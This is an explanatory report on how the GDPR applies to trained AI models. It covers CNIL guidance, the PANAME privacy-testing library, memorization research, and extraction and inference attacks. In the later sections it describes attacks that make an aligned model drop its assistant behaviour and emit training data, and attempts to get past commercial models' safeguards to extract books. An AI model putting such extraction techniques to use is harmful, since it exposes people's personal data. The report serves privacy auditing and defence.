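The EDPB wrote its opinion for authorities and says its list of evidence is neither complete nor compulsory. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has turned the opinion into instructions for developers. It began consulting developers and others in June 2024, according to its *Synthèse des contributions* (2025), and published its guidance in July 2025. The English version is *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026).

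A developer that has trained a model on personal data must always analyse whether the GDPR applies to the model. It starts by looking for signs that the model may have memorized some of the data. For many of the signs, the CNIL also suggests a remedy:

| Sign | Why it matters | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, faces or exact birth dates in the training data | They identify people precisely | Delete them, make them less specific or replace them with pseudonyms |
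| Rare or unusual records | Models tend to memorize them first | Find and remove them, or merge them into broader groups |
| Duplicated records | Models tend to memorize these first too | Remove exact and near copies |
| Many parameters relative to the amount of training data | The model can learn details of records as well as general patterns | Use a smaller model |
| No formal privacy guarantee in training | A single record may influence the model too much | Use differential privacy |
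| Personal data in fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) | The model can memorize it, as in the main training | Make the data anonymous, or fine-tune with a formal privacy guarantee |

Other signs are that the model fits its training data too closely, that it was designed to generate content resembling that data, and that successful attacks on similar models have been reported publicly. The developer can also try a few very specific prompts. If the model reproduces any training text, even text that isn't about a specific person, it has memorized some of its data, though it may have done so even if these prompts reproduce nothing.

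One strong sign can be enough to require attack tests, and they may be needed even when there are no signs. The CNIL expects most models trained on personal data to need testing. In one of its examples, an organisation trained a large language model on huge collections of unaltered internet text and must test it with attacks. The hospital's supplier would probably have to do the same unless it had cleaned its data very thoroughly.

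The same reasoning applies to models that produce no text. The CNIL describes one that predicts the risk of lung cancer from patients' locations, medical histories and habits. A few patients live in areas that the data barely covers, so their records are unusual. An attacker might be able to work out from the model's predictions whether those patients have lung cancer. The CNIL considers this sign alone enough to require attack tests.

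### The CNIL's hospital example

The CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones, because some attacks take considerable skill and resources. This order saves money when a model leaks data, since one successful extraction by reasonable means shows that the model is not anonymous. If the easy attacks fail, a developer that hopes to prove anonymity has to go on to test all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

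The CNIL gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that develops its own language model to help write reports of medical consultations. The hospital first trains the model on public text so that it learns to write. It then fine-tunes the model on medical reports that it has pseudonymised by replacing names and similar details with codes. These reports are still personal data, because someone with additional information could link them to the patients.

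The testers begin with simple queries, which extract personal data from the public text but nothing from the medical reports. This shows that the model isn't anonymous, whatever later tests find. But the hospital still doesn't know whether an attacker could extract the medical reports, which would do much more harm than the leak of public text.

The hospital can stop testing here, but it must then assume that simple attacks could also extract the medical reports, and protect the model accordingly. Or it can try harder attacks to estimate separately how likely the reports are to be extracted. If those attacks also fail to recover any reports, the hospital may be able to justify lighter safeguards, because the data that attackers can extract was already public. If they recover reports, the hospital has found a risk that the simple attacks did not reveal.

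This rule is clever because a developer gains nothing by stopping early to avoid bad news. But it can make public data seem harmless. The man's address may have been on an old web page that hardly anyone read, and a model that supplies it on request makes him much easier to find.

### Putting safeguards around a model that is not anonymous

Many developers will conclude that their model contains personal data. The CNIL says a provider may still be able to build such a model into a system with safeguards strong enough to make the likelihood of identifying anyone through the system insignificant. Use of the system could then fall outside the GDPR, although the model itself would not.

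The CNIL sets the condition that no user, even a malicious one, can access the model directly or recover it through the system by any means reasonably likely to be used. Other possible safeguards include restricting who can use the system, altering the model's outputs, encrypting the model and logging its use. Contracts that forbid misuse can support these measures but cannot replace techniques that make the data anonymous.

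| | Claim that the model is anonymous | Claim that use of the system is outside the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Are attack tests necessary? | In most cases, depending on the signs | Always |
| What should testers attack? | The model, allowing for direct access as well as queries | The system, including attempts to reach the model through it |
| Should customers see the analysis? | Sharing it is good practice | The CNIL recommends sharing or publishing enough for users to check the claim |
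| What does the GDPR still cover? | The training | The training, and the model itself, including supplying it to others |

Requiring attacks in every case makes sense for a system. A developer may be able to argue from its training data and methods that a model probably memorized nothing. But a non-anonymous model is already known to contain personal data that can be extracted, so the claim depends entirely on whether the safeguards hold, and testing that requires attacking them.

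There is a good practical argument for this route. If merely using the assistant meant processing the data of every stranger in the parameters of the supplier's model, the hospital might have to answer requests about records it can neither see nor correct, and so might every small business that uses a chatbot. The route places most of the responsibility on the companies that hold the model, which are better able to act on it, and rewards them for building and testing strong safeguards. It also fits the GDPR's definition of personal data, which depends on what people could reasonably do to identify someone.

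The personal data is still in the model. The safeguards only block access to it, and they can change much faster than the model. If the provider loosens a filter to stop the assistant refusing harmless questions, the use of the system might fall under the GDPR without any customer knowing. The same could happen if a user finds a new way past the filter. To show that the likelihood of extracting personal data is insignificant for every person in the training data, a provider would need strong evidence that the safeguards withstand attack.

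The condition about reaching the model is also a problem for systems built on open-weight models. A user who works out which model the system uses can download it and attack it on their own computer, where the system's safeguards don't apply. On a strict reading, such a system would rarely qualify.

The route is most convincing for an internal tool with a few trusted users and a well-protected model, and much less so for a chatbot that anyone can question. The CNIL notes that the analysis may differ between the two. Even where the route works, it covers only personal data from the model's training. The hospital's document store contains patients' letters, and the GDPR applies to those no matter how well the supplier protects its model.

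### What happens if the analysis is wrong

The CNIL recommends that providers regularly recheck any conclusion that a model is anonymous or that a system's safeguards are strong enough, and that they give users a way to report leaks. A provider may reach such a conclusion in good faith and later learn that someone has extracted personal data, because the provider overlooked a weakness or because attack methods improved.

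When a provider learns of a leak, it should stop anyone from exploiting the weakness further and, if possible, find out whether anyone already has. It must also consider whether a personal data breach has occurred. If so, it must document the breach and, if people are at risk, notify the CNIL within 72 hours. If the risk is high, it must also inform the people affected. Informing the man could be difficult for the supplier of the hospital's model, which has no relationship with him and may be able to contact him only at the leaked address.

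According to the CNIL, a provider may escape liability for a breach if it carried out and documented a sufficient analysis, an unforeseeable advance later made the extraction possible, and it responded properly. A provider would find it hard to call a leak unforeseeable if it had never tested for an attack that researchers had already published. Test records can therefore protect a company as well as incriminate it, which weakens the argument for not testing.

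In serious cases, the CNIL may require the provider to retrain or remove the model. For a large model, either could cost far more than the tests that might have prevented it.

### PANAME

A small company may accept all of this and still not know how to attack its own model. In June 2025 the CNIL and its partners started PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models), a project to build a shared library of testing software. Companies needed one, according to the CNIL's *PANAME* (2025), because research on privacy attacks was scattered across many papers, the accompanying code often took a lot of work to adapt for commercial use, and there was no standard way to program the tests.

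The CNIL led the project and handled the legal side. PEReN, a French government centre of expertise on digital platforms, was mainly responsible for writing the software. The cybersecurity agency ANSSI contributed its knowledge of attacks, and a research project led by the computer science institute Inria provided scientific direction. The partners allowed 18 months for the work.

Early in 2026, the CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026) invited organisations to try the library on their own models, without payment. The application form had questions about how the software could access each model. The options went beyond a chat window to include the model's raw scores and some of the internal values that developers use in training. The form also had a question about whether applicants could supply shadow models, which are stand-ins for comparison that some attacks need. Training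 these can be expensive, even though the library is free.

A tester who extracts someone's address from a model is probably processing personal data too. In the call, the CNIL considered that the volunteers' tests could count as scientific research, provided that the volunteers had obtained their models and data lawfully, identified a legal basis and made no decisions about individuals from the results. They also needed appropriate safeguards, such as a secure environment open only to authorised people. A company that later uses the library for routine compliance checks may need a different justification.

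The partners published the first version of PANAME on 7 December 2026, as Lausson reports in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (2026). This was almost exactly on schedule. About thirty volunteer companies had already tested the software, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*. PANAME connects to a model, prepares the test data, runs the attacks, measures risk and produces a report. Its attacks include membership inference, attribute inference and the reconstruction of training data, and it can work with or without access to a model's internals.

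PANAME can connect to models through a common type of API, so even the hospital might be able to run some of the tests on its supplier's model. Without the training data, the hospital could still check for records it already has, such as its own published staff directory, but it would have no reason to check for the address of a man it has never heard of. The supplier could do a much better search because it has the training data.

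The partners warn that a clean result does not rule out a leak, which is also the EDPB's view. A standard library should make results easier to compare and leave companies with fewer excuses for not testing. But it could also encourage them to run only the standard attacks, even after a new one has appeared. A person still has to decide whether the risk the software measures is legally insignificant.

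### Guidance still to come

The CNIL has given more detail on how to find out whether a model contains personal data than on what a developer must do if it does. In general, the developer needs a legal basis, must inform people and let them exercise their rights, and has to keep the model secure. But it is unclear how a developer should correct or delete one person's address in a model with billions of parameters, or how much protection is enough. The CNIL has promised recommendations on models that are not anonymous, including open-source ones, and plans to consult the public on them. The subject was on its list of work for 2026, according to Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*.

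The EDPB said in a footnote to its 2024 opinion that it planned guidelines on anonymisation and on scraping web data for generative AI. The anonymisation guidelines could be especially useful if they specified how small a likelihood must be to count as insignificant. Without such a limit, two developers could run the same attacks on similar models, get the same results and reach opposite conclusions about whether the GDPR applies.

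## How personal data leaks from a trained model

Europe's data protection authorities want to know how likely someone is to extract personal data from a model. The likelihood depends on what the model has retained from its training and on how hard people try to recover it. Researchers have measured both, mostly on models whose training data is public.

### Why a model retains some of its training data

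A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Most of these adjustments teach the model general patterns. After training on enough letters, for example, it will predict "sincerely" after "yours" in a letter that was not in its training data.

An address is different because the rules of English can't predict it. Suppose, in an invented example, that the man who has never been a patient once appeared on a gardening club's web page: "Edwin Marlow, our new treasurer, lives at 14 Quarry Lane." The model can get better at predicting 14 rather than 41 only by linking this name to this address, and the training algorithm makes that adjustment just as it would make one that improved the model's grammar.

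Theory also gives a reason to expect memorization. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains that real data has a "long tail" of rare cases, and a model doesn't see enough similar ones to learn a general rule for them. To predict these cases nearly as well as possible, it may have to memorize them. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorization, adds that useless examples in the tail, such as Marlow's address, look just like useful ones during training, so a model probably memorizes both. The theory helps explain why models memorize, but it is about predicting labels, such as the name of the animal in a photograph, and doesn't explain how often a chatbot will recite a web page.

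A language model is much more likely to reproduce a passage that appears many times in its training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested this by giving the open GPT-Neo models the beginnings of passages from their training data and counting how often they reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. The models rarely did so for passages with only a few copies, but the success rate rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages reproduced by 19 percentage points.

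To check whether larger models were simply better at guessing, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2, an older family of models trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of the difference came from memorization. The researchers deliberately chose many repeated passages, so 40% is far higher than the share of all training data that the model could reproduce.

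Repeated passages may also differ from other text in ways that make them easier to learn. To avoid this problem, *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned how many times each test passage would appear in the training data, from zero to 256. The passages included biographies assembled from random details. How strongly a model memorized a passage depended on the number of copies relative to the size of the training data. The same number of copies led to weaker memorization in a model trained on 500 billion tokens than in one trained on 100 billion.

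Memorization also depended on when the planted text appeared. The finished model had forgotten text that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it memorized more when all the copies appeared in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use more training data and put sensitive text early. Both steps would help Marlow, but neither is a guarantee. A developer that adds more web text will probably add other people's addresses too, and it has to find the sensitive records before it can move them.

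Larger models memorize text after fewer repetitions in the training data, but size alone is a poor predictor of risk. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that memorization rises with size within a family of models but varies considerably between families. OLMo 3, a family of open models, memorizes less than OLMo 2 at the same sizes, despite being more capable.

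The CNIL lists both rare records and duplicated records as warning signs. A record can be both, because the CNIL considers a record rare if few others resemble it, regardless of how many copies exist. For example, an unusual name and phone number are both rare and duplicated if they appear in a staff directory that fifty websites have copied.

It is less clear whether a model memorizes a record that appears only once. *Position* (2026) cites research that a model needs to see a passage more than a few times to memorize it word for word. However, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, found that 6.6% of the texts a model called Comma produced without a prompt contained passages of at least 50 tokens that occur exactly once in the training data. Some of these passages may have near copies that differ by a word or two, so this doesn't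 prove that one appearance is enough. Still, a developer that found Marlow's address on only one page could not safely assume that the model hadn't memorized it.

### Extractable and discoverable memorization

Whether a model has "memorized" a record depends partly on what the person prompting it already knows. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) gives two definitions, in which X is the training data and Gen(p) is the text the model generates from a prompt p.

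- **Extractable memorization:** the model has memorized an example x from X in this sense if an attacker who has no access to X can find a prompt p such that Gen(p) = x.
- **Discoverable memorization:** suppose X contains a beginning p followed directly by x. The model has memorized x in this sense if Gen(p) = x.

If a gardening club's page in the training data says "Edwin Marlow, our new treasurer, lives at 14 Quarry Lane", the address is discoverable when a tester can enter the words before it and have the model complete the sentence correctly. It is extractable when a stranger who has never seen the page can get it from the model with their own prompt.

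Testing for discoverable memorization requires the training data, which an attacker usually lacks, so extractable memorization is closer to the danger that Marlow faces. But a test for extractable memorization covers only the prompts the testers think to try, and an attacker may think of a better one.

Nasr and colleagues compared extraction with prompting the model with the true beginnings of passages, using 16,647 passages from the training data of a 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model. The model completed 5,010 passages when given their true beginnings. Extraction recovered just over a third of those 5,010, even after the model had generated several hundred billion tokens. It also recovered 618 passages that the model had failed to complete from their beginnings. Developers therefore cannot treat a test with true beginnings as an upper limit on what an attacker could obtain.

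The result also depends on how much of the record the tester supplies. In experiments by Carlini and colleagues, the largest model completed 33% of the chosen passages when given the first 50 tokens and 65% when given the first 450. The need for longer excerpts helps protect people from attackers, who seldom have 450 tokens of the original text. But a developer who tests only with short excerpts will miss much of what the model has memorized.

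### Tests on nine open models

The 2023 paper by Nasr and colleagues is best known for an attack on ChatGPT, but its tests on open models are easier to interpret because anyone can search those models' training data. The researchers prompted nine models with short pieces of public text, chosen without using the training data, and had each model generate a billion tokens. They then searched the training data for exact matches to the output that were at least 50 tokens long.

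| Model | Parameters (billions) | Share of output memorized | Different 50-token strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 | 0.160% | 365,479 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 | 0.236% | 444,948 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | 0.220% | 591,475 |
| Pythia | 1.4 | 0.453% | 811,384 |
| Pythia, duplicates removed | 1.4 | 0.578% | 837,582 |
| Pythia | 6.9 | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| Pythia, duplicates removed | 6.9 | 0.596% | 1,313,758 |
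| RedPajama | 3 | 0.772% | 1,596,928 |
| RedPajama | 7 | 1.438% | 2,899,995 |

Earlier researchers had confirmed only about 600 memorized examples in GPT-2 because they had to check each one by hand with a search engine. Earlier models had seemed safe in large part because memorization was hard to check.

The percentages are shares of the models' output, not of their training data. The last column counts different 50-token strings, not documents or people. Overlapping strings count separately, so a single 60-token passage can account for eleven of them.

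Removing duplicates did not lower the figures for Pythia, which seems to contradict the evidence on repetition, but the comparison is not fair. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2024) notes that the standard Pythia models went through their training data once, while the versions without duplicates went through theirs about one and a half times. The extra repetition undoes some of the benefit of removing duplicates.

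Nasr and colleagues chose 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, to exclude coincidences. They compared the training data with news articles written later, found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, and doubled that figure to be safe. The standard is sensible for proving that models memorize, but it suits personal data badly. The sentence about Marlow is far shorter than 50 tokens, so a model could recite all of it and it would not count in the table.

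These models are old, and none had more than 7 billion parameters. Barmina and colleagues tested newer ones, including a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3. They counted the share of outputs that contained a match of at least 50 tokens, so their percentages aren't comparable with those in the table. When the prompt was an everyday sentence, 0.4% to 0.9% of outputs contained such a match, compared with 9.0% to 13.6% when the prompt was the beginning of a training document. With no prompt, OLMo 3 produced a match in 41.4% of its outputs.

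Most of what the models reproduced without a prompt was harmless, widely copied material, such as software licences and coding exercises. No one was trying to extract it, so these were cases of regurgitation rather than attack. All the models were base models, and Barmina and colleagues warn that further training could raise or lower the rate. The hospital's assistant uses an aligned model, so these percentages do not predict how often it will recite training data to a patient.

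### Why the count keeps rising

The totals in the table describe what came out in the first billion tokens. Some memorized strings are much more probable than others. The probable ones appear early and then keep reappearing, while the improbable ones emerge slowly. If string i has probability qᵢ of appearing in any one output, the expected number of different strings after n outputs is

Σ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)ⁿ]

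Suppose a model has memorized 100 strings that each appear on average once in 1,000 outputs, and 10,000 strings that each appear on average once in a million. After 1,000 outputs, a tester would expect to have seen about 63 of the common strings and 10 of the rare ones, or 73 out of 10,100. After a million, the tester would have seen all the common ones and about 6,300 of the rare ones.

The GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters produced about 590,000 different memorized strings in the first billion tokens it generated. When Nasr and colleagues generated 500 times as much text, the number rose to more than 30 million.

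The researchers tried to estimate the final number of memorized strings from a smaller sample. They used Good–Turing estimation, which estimates how often a new string will turn up from the number seen only once or a few times. The mark-and-recapture method that ecologists use to count fish was unsuitable because it assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, and some memorized strings are more likely to appear than others. From the first billion tokens, Good–Turing estimation predicted about 3.6 million strings, less than an eighth of what the longer run found.

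A short test can rank two models in the wrong order. The smallest Pythia model at first produced more memorized strings than the large GPT-Neo model, but it ran out of new ones sooner and GPT-Neo overtook it. A hospital that chose the model with fewer leaks in a short test could end up with the one that leaks more overall.

Attackers can also extract more by combining results from different prompts and models. More and colleagues found that changing the prompt slightly, or using a model of another size or from another stage of training, brought out different passages. By pooling the results, an attacker could extract up to twice as much text overall and about 1.5 times as much personal information. If a developer publishes several sizes of a model trained on the same data, testing only the largest will miss some of what an attacker could find.

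### Asking the same question many times

Repetition also helps an attacker seeking one particular record. If a model has a 0.001 probability of revealing a phone number on each attempt, a tester who asks once will almost certainly miss it. The probability that the number appears at least once rises to 63% in 1,000 independent attempts and 95% in 3,000. An attacker with a script could send 3,000 requests in an afternoon unless the provider limited them.

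Many developers measure memorization with a single attempt per prompt, using greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token. This gives the same answer every time, but it can miss text that the model is quite likely to produce. In one example from *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024), greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of a training passage. The correct next token was only the second most probable, so the output diverged from the passage and the test recorded a failure. With ordinary random sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage, so an attacker would need about six attempts on average.

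Hayes and colleagues propose reporting how many attempts it would take to obtain a passage with a chosen level of certainty. If each attempt produces the passage with probability q, then to obtain it at least once with probability c, an attacker needs

n ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − q)

A tester would need 2,995 attempts to be 95% certain of extracting the phone number. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can calculate q without making any attempts.

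The researchers applied this to 10,000 emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, which were in the training data of the Pythia models. For the model with 2.8 billion parameters, greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the emails, while repeated sampling could eventually reproduce up to 9.04%. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The gap between the two methods was wider for the larger model, and in a separate test on phone numbers it widened with the number of copies.

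Enough attempts might produce almost any email by luck, so the researchers calculated how often the 2.8-billion-parameter model would produce emails it had not seen in training. Even with a very large number of attempts, fewer than 1% of the unseen emails had a 10% chance of appearing, compared with more than 5% of the Enron emails.

Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk. Most users who can send only a few prompts will never see a passage that has a low probability on each attempt, even if greedy decoding finds it. Limiting requests is therefore a safeguard, though an attacker with many accounts may get around it.

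An attacker also has to recognise the right answer. If the correct phone number appears once in 1,000 attempts, the other 999 may contain wrong numbers that look just as convincing. This sometimes protects the person, but an attacker can easily check a phone number by calling it.

### What counts as evidence of memorization

A match with the training data doesn't always come from memorization. A chatbot asked to repeat a sentence will usually do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave this task to a version of OLMo 2. The model correctly repeated about 70% of passages from its training data and about 71% of passages written after that data was complete. Counting this repetition as extraction would be an obvious mistake, but researchers can make the same mistake less obviously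 when the matching text is short or predictable.

A July 2026 paper adds a matched comparison to the definition of extractable memorization. Testers run the same test on similar text that cannot have been in the training data, and claim memorization only if the model gives the training text a higher probability than the comparison results can explain.

Researchers tested OLMo 2 on 5,000 Wikipedia passages it had seen in training and 5,000 newer ones. When the model had to supply the next 10 tokens, it completed 7.54% of the training passages. Judging by the newer passages, about 1.84% would probably have matched anyway, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could have been good prediction. When it had to supply 50 tokens, it completed only 0.74% of the training passages, but almost none of the newer ones. These results support the 50-token standard and cast doubt on studies that count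 much shorter matches.

Unlike the 2023 definition, the new one also requires that an attacker be able to obtain the text, with near certainty, within a realistic number of attempts. Cooper and colleagues show how much this matters with *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Meta's model Llama 3.1 70B. Using a later novel by the same author for comparison, they found that the model had memorized 68.5% of the book, but that an attacker with 100,000 attempts per passage could extract only 12.3% word for word. Extracting a passage right at the threshold for memorization would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or almost seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second.

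Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization, which is a fact about the model, from extraction, which is a fact about its outputs. A developer can therefore be right that nobody will ever extract Marlow's address through a chat window, but wrong that the model doesn't contain it. A failed comparison doesn't show that the address is absent, since another prompt might reveal it.

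This distinction matters for the EDPB's test of anonymity, which covers direct access to the model as well as queries. If Quarry Lane has 60 houses, an attacker who can see the probabilities has only 60 candidates to compare. Even a very small probability could reveal which house is Marlow's if it is much larger than the other 59.

The paper's implications for short personal details are less clear. The ten digits of a phone number are mostly unpredictable, unlike many runs of ten ordinary words, so a short match could still be strong evidence. To show that it is, a tester would have to compare the number with those of similar people who were not in the training data. The paper's experiments used encyclopedia entries and books, so someone would still have to work out a fair comparison for phone numbers and addresses.

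### The other attacks on regulators' lists

The EDPB and the CNIL also name attacks other than getting a model to reproduce its training data. For large language models, attribute inference and reconstruction are the most serious of these because they can reveal new facts about a person. Membership inference is usually weak against text that a model was trained on only once, and model inversion is mainly a concern for other kinds of model.

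**Membership inference** is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. The answer may not matter much if the record is a public web page, but if the model was trained on the records of an addiction clinic, it could reveal that someone had been a patient there.

Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they were trained on, but they also give high probabilities to some text they have never seen. The strongest attacks allow for this by comparing the model with reference models, some trained with the record and some without. Training even one large language model is expensive, so most researchers had used weaker attacks, which often did little better than guessing. It was unclear whether the attacks were too weak or language models were hard to attack in this way.

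In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to test how well an attack can tell whether a record was in a model's training data. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack gives a higher score to a random record from the training data than to a random one from outside it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect attack 1. When models went through an appropriate amount of data once, as is typical, the strongest attack never reached 0.7. For the largest model, with about a billion parameters, it scored 0.553.

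Even among the 1,000 records that a membership inference attack ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, 287 were not in it. None of the other 713 could realistically be extracted. An attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting the easiest one. A developer therefore can't use membership inference as a substitute for an extraction test, or the reverse.

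These results are reassuring for a record that appears once in a huge collection of web text, although the models were small by today's standards. The attacks work better on repeated records. In the *Hubble* experiment, they scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on biographies that had appeared once, but close to 1 on those that had appeared 64 times. Training on the same data more than once also helps the attacker. When Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained a model twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it, the score rose from 0.620 to 0.744. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand patient reports, going through them several times, should therefore take membership inference much more seriously than the supplier of its base model needs to.

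In **model inversion**, an attacker tries to work backwards from a model's outputs to the kind of data that produced them. In the classic example, the attacker knows only a person's name and tries to use a face-recognition model to recover a picture resembling that person. A language model already produces text, so an attacker can usually try to extract the record itself. Inversion is more relevant to models that output a score or a category, such as the CNIL's example of a model that predicts lung cancer.

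In **attribute inference**, an attacker uses known facts about someone to learn another. Wei and colleagues tested this on their planted biographies, which included birthplaces, universities and email addresses. When the attacker already knew most of the other details, the 8-billion-parameter model revealed the missing one almost every time after training on only 16 copies of the biography. The attack succeeded much less often when the attacker knew only the name. Marlow is therefore at greater risk from a former colleague, who already knows some of these details, than from a stranger.

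The researchers also planted conversations in which people revealed their interests and habits indirectly. Given a username, the model hardly ever picked the right description of the person from ten candidates. Given the description, however, it picked the right username 34% of the time in the best case, compared with 10% by chance. A tester who had only given the model usernames would have concluded that it revealed nothing.

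**Reconstruction** aims to rebuild all or most of a record, and an approximate copy may be enough. For language models it overlaps with extraction, but the attacker doesn't need the original wording. Wei and colleagues trained another model on many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. That model still revealed the personal details, and for biographies with many versions it was better than the original model at supplying those details from the name alone. Even if a developer deleted every duplicate of the gardening club's page, the model could still learn Marlow's address from a dozen other pages that gave it in different words.

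## What tests of the finished system find and what they miss

A developer with every parameter and all the training data could search its model for Edwin Marlow's address, but no test of the model alone can check the hospital's permissions. The hospital's red team is needed for that, even if it is poorly equipped to find the address.

### Faults in the assembled system

Each time a patient asks a question, the software that searches the document store must check which letters that patient may see before it passes any text to the model. Suppose it checks permissions for letters but not for scanned attachments. Testers can find the fault by logging in as one invented patient and asking about another. The fault is in the search software, since the model only answers from the text it receives.

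Many assistants keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next, which causes subtler problems. If a woman and her adult son manage their appointments through one account, the assistant might mention her test result while answering him. A security specialist might not call this a fault, because nobody has broken in and every permission is correct, but a tester who thinks about how families use the website probably would.

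Connected tools can give the model more data than it needs to answer a question. An appointment tool might return the clinic's whole list for the day and rely on the model to mention only one entry. The model might then reveal other patients' appointments if someone asks who else is coming. Leaks between users' sessions are harder to provoke because they may occur only when two patients use the assistant at the same moment, or when the website is busy. A small team working in turns could easily miss them.

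The assistant can also infer personal facts from ordinary text, and how much it can infer depends on what information the system combines. A patient's messages may reveal little by themselves, but if the assistant also has the times of her appointments, a leaflet she opened and a note it saved in March, it may be able to guess that she is having fertility treatment. To test for this, testers have to give the assistant realistic collections of individually harmless details about invented patients and see what it concludes.

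One documented system fault was a bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, a workplace assistant that can read its user's emails. Users can label an email confidential so that Copilot skips it, according to CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails*. In January 2026, Microsoft learned that Copilot was summarising some labelled emails anyway. The bug affected sent emails and drafts but not the inbox, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. Testers who put labelled emails only in the inbox would have missed it.

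Microsoft changed the configuration to fix the problem. Its notice had also appeared on a support dashboard for NHS workers in England. TahawulTech reports that the NHS told BBC News the emails stayed with the people who had written them and the bug had not exposed patient information. On that account, Copilot processed emails it should not have but didn't show them to other people. That is a much smaller harm than a leak, though staff who rely on a confidentiality label need it to work. Testing the model could not have revealed the bug, because the mistake was in the software that chose which emails to give it.

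Some faults are outside the conversation. Ofonagoro (2026), in *One DNS Query Revealed 6,800 Meta Muse Chat Links*, reports that researchers found links to more than 6,800 shared conversations with Meta's assistant Muse in records of the domain name system, the internet's address directory. The conversations included internal company documents, according to Washenko (2026), in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*. Washenko says the researchers accessed all 6,800, while other reports mention only that they found the links.

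Meta suspended the sharing feature. Forty pages tested afterwards no longer opened, but their addresses were still registered, according to Radar Digital's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (2026). That matters because the public records had included the conversations' titles. A red team that attacked Muse only by chatting with it could have missed this, so a system-level test has to cover the website and its infrastructure as well as the assistant's answers.

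### The ChatGPT experiment of 2023

After measuring leaks from nine open models, Nasr and colleagues used the same method on gpt-3.5-turbo, an aligned model that powered ChatGPT at the time. The model revealed almost none of its training data and seemed about 50 times more private than any earlier model. An auditor who stopped there could have written a favourable report.

The researchers suspected that alignment was keeping training data out of the model's output. They found an attack that made the model stop responding like an assistant and produce text like that of ordinary web pages. It then produced training data 150 times as often as before, and three times as often as the base model. In the strongest version of the attack, more than 5% of the output was passages of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the training data. Some of the output contained real email addresses and phone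 numbers.

OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the researchers combined several public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte substitute and searched it for matches to the model's output. They recovered more than 10,000 training examples for $200 in query fees, though they could confirm only text that was also in their substitute. They estimated that an attacker who spent more could extract over ten times as much.

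The attack was specific to this model and, as far as the researchers knew, did not work on any other commercial model they had tested. They reported it to OpenAI in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. The model is now several generations old, so these figures don't show how much a 2026 assistant leaks. But about 100 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and apparently none of them had noticed that it could reveal training data at this rate. The researchers believed even the best memorization tests of the time would have missed it.

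They concluded that companies should test the base model, the aligned model and the finished product, and use outside testers as well as their own. They also raised an objection to this advice. A base model trained on internet text can write hate speech, but that doesn't mean the aligned model will, since alignment is partly meant to prevent it.

The objection is weaker for privacy. A model can generate new hate speech from general patterns in language, but it can't reliably produce Marlow's correct address unless it has retained the address or the system supplies it. A developer can test the base model to find out whether it has memorized any data that alignment training could hide.

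The researchers also distinguished a vulnerability, which is a flaw, from an exploit, which is an attack that uses it. A developer could block their exploit by training the model to refuse that kind of input or by adding a filter, but the memorized data would remain in the parameters, and a different attack might reach it.

Red-team reports can easily blur the difference between blocking one prompt and removing the flaw. Suppose the hospital's testers extract Marlow's address and the supplier blocks the wording they used. That wording no longer works in the retest, and the report lists the leak as fixed. Someone who tries a different wording may still get the address. To support a claim that the flaw is gone, the supplier would need evidence that the model no longer contains the address, and the hospital can't obtain that evidence through its website.

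### Assistant training hides memorized text

Many extraction tests rely on a base model's tendency to continue whatever text it receives. An aligned model answers questions instead, and often declines requests for private or copyrighted text, so these tests can miss most of what the model has memorized.

Commercial assistants have gained more safeguards since 2023, and some have still reproduced long passages from their training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only long passages that matched the book almost word for word. These are their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, each from a single run:

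| Model | Share of the book extracted | Attempts needed to get past the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
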